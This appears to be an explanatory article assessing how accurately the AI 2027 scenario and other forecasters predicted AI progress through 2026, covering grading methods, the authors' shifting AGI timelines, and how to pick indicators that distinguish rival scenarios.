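The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the individual results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. They averaged by category instead, because they think the computing forecasts are less informative about how capable AI is becoming. That choice is sensible, and it lowered their own grade. The prediction used for comparison can matter even more. METR's time horizon, measured at an 80 percent success rate, was growing at 104 percent of the pace in one run of the team's original model but at 66 percent of the pace in the chart the team had published by mistake.

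The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was much lower, at 17 percent. When the newsletter Second Thoughts cited this as the most important part of the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025. For example, a forecaster might think AI makes research 1.3 times as fast today and will make it 1.5 times as fast in nine months. If the true figures turn out to be 1.1 and 1.3, the speed-up has grown as much as forecast, but the graded pace is zero because the speed-up has only just reached the forecaster's starting estimate of 1.3. A grader should record this kind of mistake about the starting point separately from a mistake about the rate of change.

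*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade for overall pace to 70 to 90 percent in August 2026. This grade isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the team had dropped some old predictions, including inaccurate ones about benchmark scores for mid-2025. The team also found clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The scenario also describes the leading American company as secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff at that point, and the team doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had achieved this. The largest numerical miss was on how much the public cares about AI, where the chosen survey showed no increase.

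METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic then reversed the worst grade. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. *AI 2027* reaches that level 24 months after publication, but it had taken only 19, so events had moved at about 126 percent of the scenario's pace. The team's own model did worse than the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent.

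Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments than the past trend would suggest, since computing power is more useful when researchers are more productive. Doubling the growth of that computing power could make progress 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI. Tadepalli also cites a survey at OpenAI in which the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep using the newest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, but it would have to make them seven times as fast to explain Anthropic's acceleration. The most important grade went from 17 to about 126 percent in nine months, and both figures are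 estimates that experts dispute.

Other measures for the end of 2026 give mixed results for *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project said in February that the scenario implied annualised revenue of $55 billion at the leading company, which Anthropic has passed. The scenario also implied that AI would complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, with 80 percent success. Todd forecast in 2025 that this time horizon would be six hours, which still seemed on track in October. If that forecast is right, the time horizon will be a twentieth of what the scenario requires, or more than four doublings behind.

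### How the authors' own dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the authors' past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Some of the early dates are reconstructed from related forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
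|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's dates moved later in 2025, partly because the team found errors in its model and METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo's median moved later by between two and three years, and in January several newspapers reported that he had postponed the end of the world. Some of them compared his new median with the scenario's modal year, 2027, which made the change look like nearly four years.

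The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited faster growth in METR's time horizon as a main reason, along with how impressed Kokotajlo was by Claude Opus 4.6. The August update changed little. In November, team members' estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent, so for some of them the median was back in 2027.

Changing a forecast in both directions isn't a sign of bad judgment, because forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now. But four or five revisions in the same direction, as in 2025, may mean that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to each piece of news. Tadepalli suspects the opposite fault in November, that people are moving their dates earlier much too quickly.

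The medians also help to interpret the 65 percent. The scenario reaches AGI around the middle of 2027, about 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was the middle of 2028, 39 months after publication, so he expected events to move at about 70 percent of the scenario's pace, close to the 65 percent he later measured. Lifland's median was 2031, so the measured pace was much faster than he expected.

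### How other forecasters did

Todd compared a wider group's forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

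The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but he takes the figure of 70 to 90 percent from its authors, so it is not an independent grade. Most of the forecasts he scores concern what AI can do or how much money AI companies make, the areas where progress was fastest. On economic growth and employment, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect by now.

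### What a partial match proves

A scenario can match events for two years and still be wrong about the third. A commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which AI improves much as before until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. If the first story comes true, that is little evidence for the second. *AI as Normal Technology* also allows for better coding agents and rising revenue, so these developments can't show which account is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still expect AGI at very different times.

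Tadepalli makes the same objection to the November update. METR's estimate is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but METR did not study the next step, from a superhuman researcher to an AI that is better than experts at everything. People who expect superintelligence much later mostly doubt that step, because it may require data from outside the laboratory.

A correct prediction counts for more if other people thought it unlikely at the time. Few people in 2021 expected chatbots to become agents by 2026, so Kokotajlo's success in predicting this is good evidence that he understands the technology. It is weaker evidence for the later parts of *AI 2027*, which depend on events unlike any he has predicted before.

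Graders also tend to be generous with vague claims. *AI 2027* said coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not see especially heavy use of agents this way, but decided that "the spirit of the prediction" was correct because agents were working more independently. That is fair as commentary, but a critic could as easily have called the prediction wrong. A group can ask one supporter and one opponent of each scenario to grade it separately, and treat any claim they disagree on as undecided.

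### When a scenario affects what it predicts

Publishing a scenario can change the events it describes. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that the goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, but they also hope to start a conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures". The AI Futures Project published proposals for American regulation in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. If governments slow AI down because of such warnings, the forecast will be wrong partly because people believed it. A scenario can also help bring about what it describes, for example if its account of a race between America and China persuades officials in each country that the other won't hold back.

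The effect on the author is easier to see. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after *What 2026 Looks Like*, and after he joined, his median forecast for AGI moved from 2029 to 2027. He had better information by then, but he also had colleagues who were trying to build AGI, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the change.

Authors can separate a forecast about technology from one about politics by stating a condition. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption also gives the forecasters an excuse if AGI comes late, so they should say now what would count as a slowdown, such as a law that stops the largest training runs for at least six months. Earlier forecasts don't all share this assumption, so a grader shouldn't treat them as answers to exactly the same question.

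### Choosing indicators on which rivals disagree

An event is a useful indicator if supporters of rival scenarios give it very different probabilities. The table uses invented figures to show how far each of three events, if it happened by the end of 2028, would shift the odds between Fast Research and Slow Spread.

| Event | If Fast Research is right | If Slow Spread is right | Odds shift if it happens | Odds shift if it doesn't |
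|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research at a leading company | 95% | 95% | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| AI companies' revenue doubles during 2028 | 60% | 50% | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| One company progresses at least three times as fast as in 2026, for six months | 85% | 5% | × 17 | × 0.16 |

The first event would make headlines but wouldn't help the group judge which scenario is right. The third would nearly settle that question, whatever the result, provided that the group has agreed how to measure progress and the company lets someone measure it. If the company is likely to keep its figures secret, the group needs a second indicator that outsiders can see, such as how quickly the company's released models improve.

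A useful indicator for comparing *AI 2027* with *AI as Normal Technology* would test whether skill gained in the laboratory carries over to work that AI has hardly practised. The joint predictions of November 2025 can't separate the two scenarios, because both teams agreed on them. For example, by the end of 2029, will an AI with no training on hospital schedules run a large hospital's operating theatres for three months, without human correction, as well as the staff did? Kokotajlo's team should think this fairly likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor should not. A trial on a realistic simulation should also count, because a hospital might refuse a real one for legal reasons. The prediction could then fail because of slow adoption, on which the two teams already partly agree, and not because the AI lacked the skill.

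Second Thoughts originally said that the rival views' predictions don't diverge until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that there would be plenty of evidence before then, and the newsletter changed its wording to "do not diverge much". He also worried that people would ignore this evidence because no single piece would be conclusive. But weak evidence can add up. Five independent events, each twice as likely on one scenario as on the other, would together shift the odds by a factor of 32, though they would shift them much less if they all depended on the same company's research.
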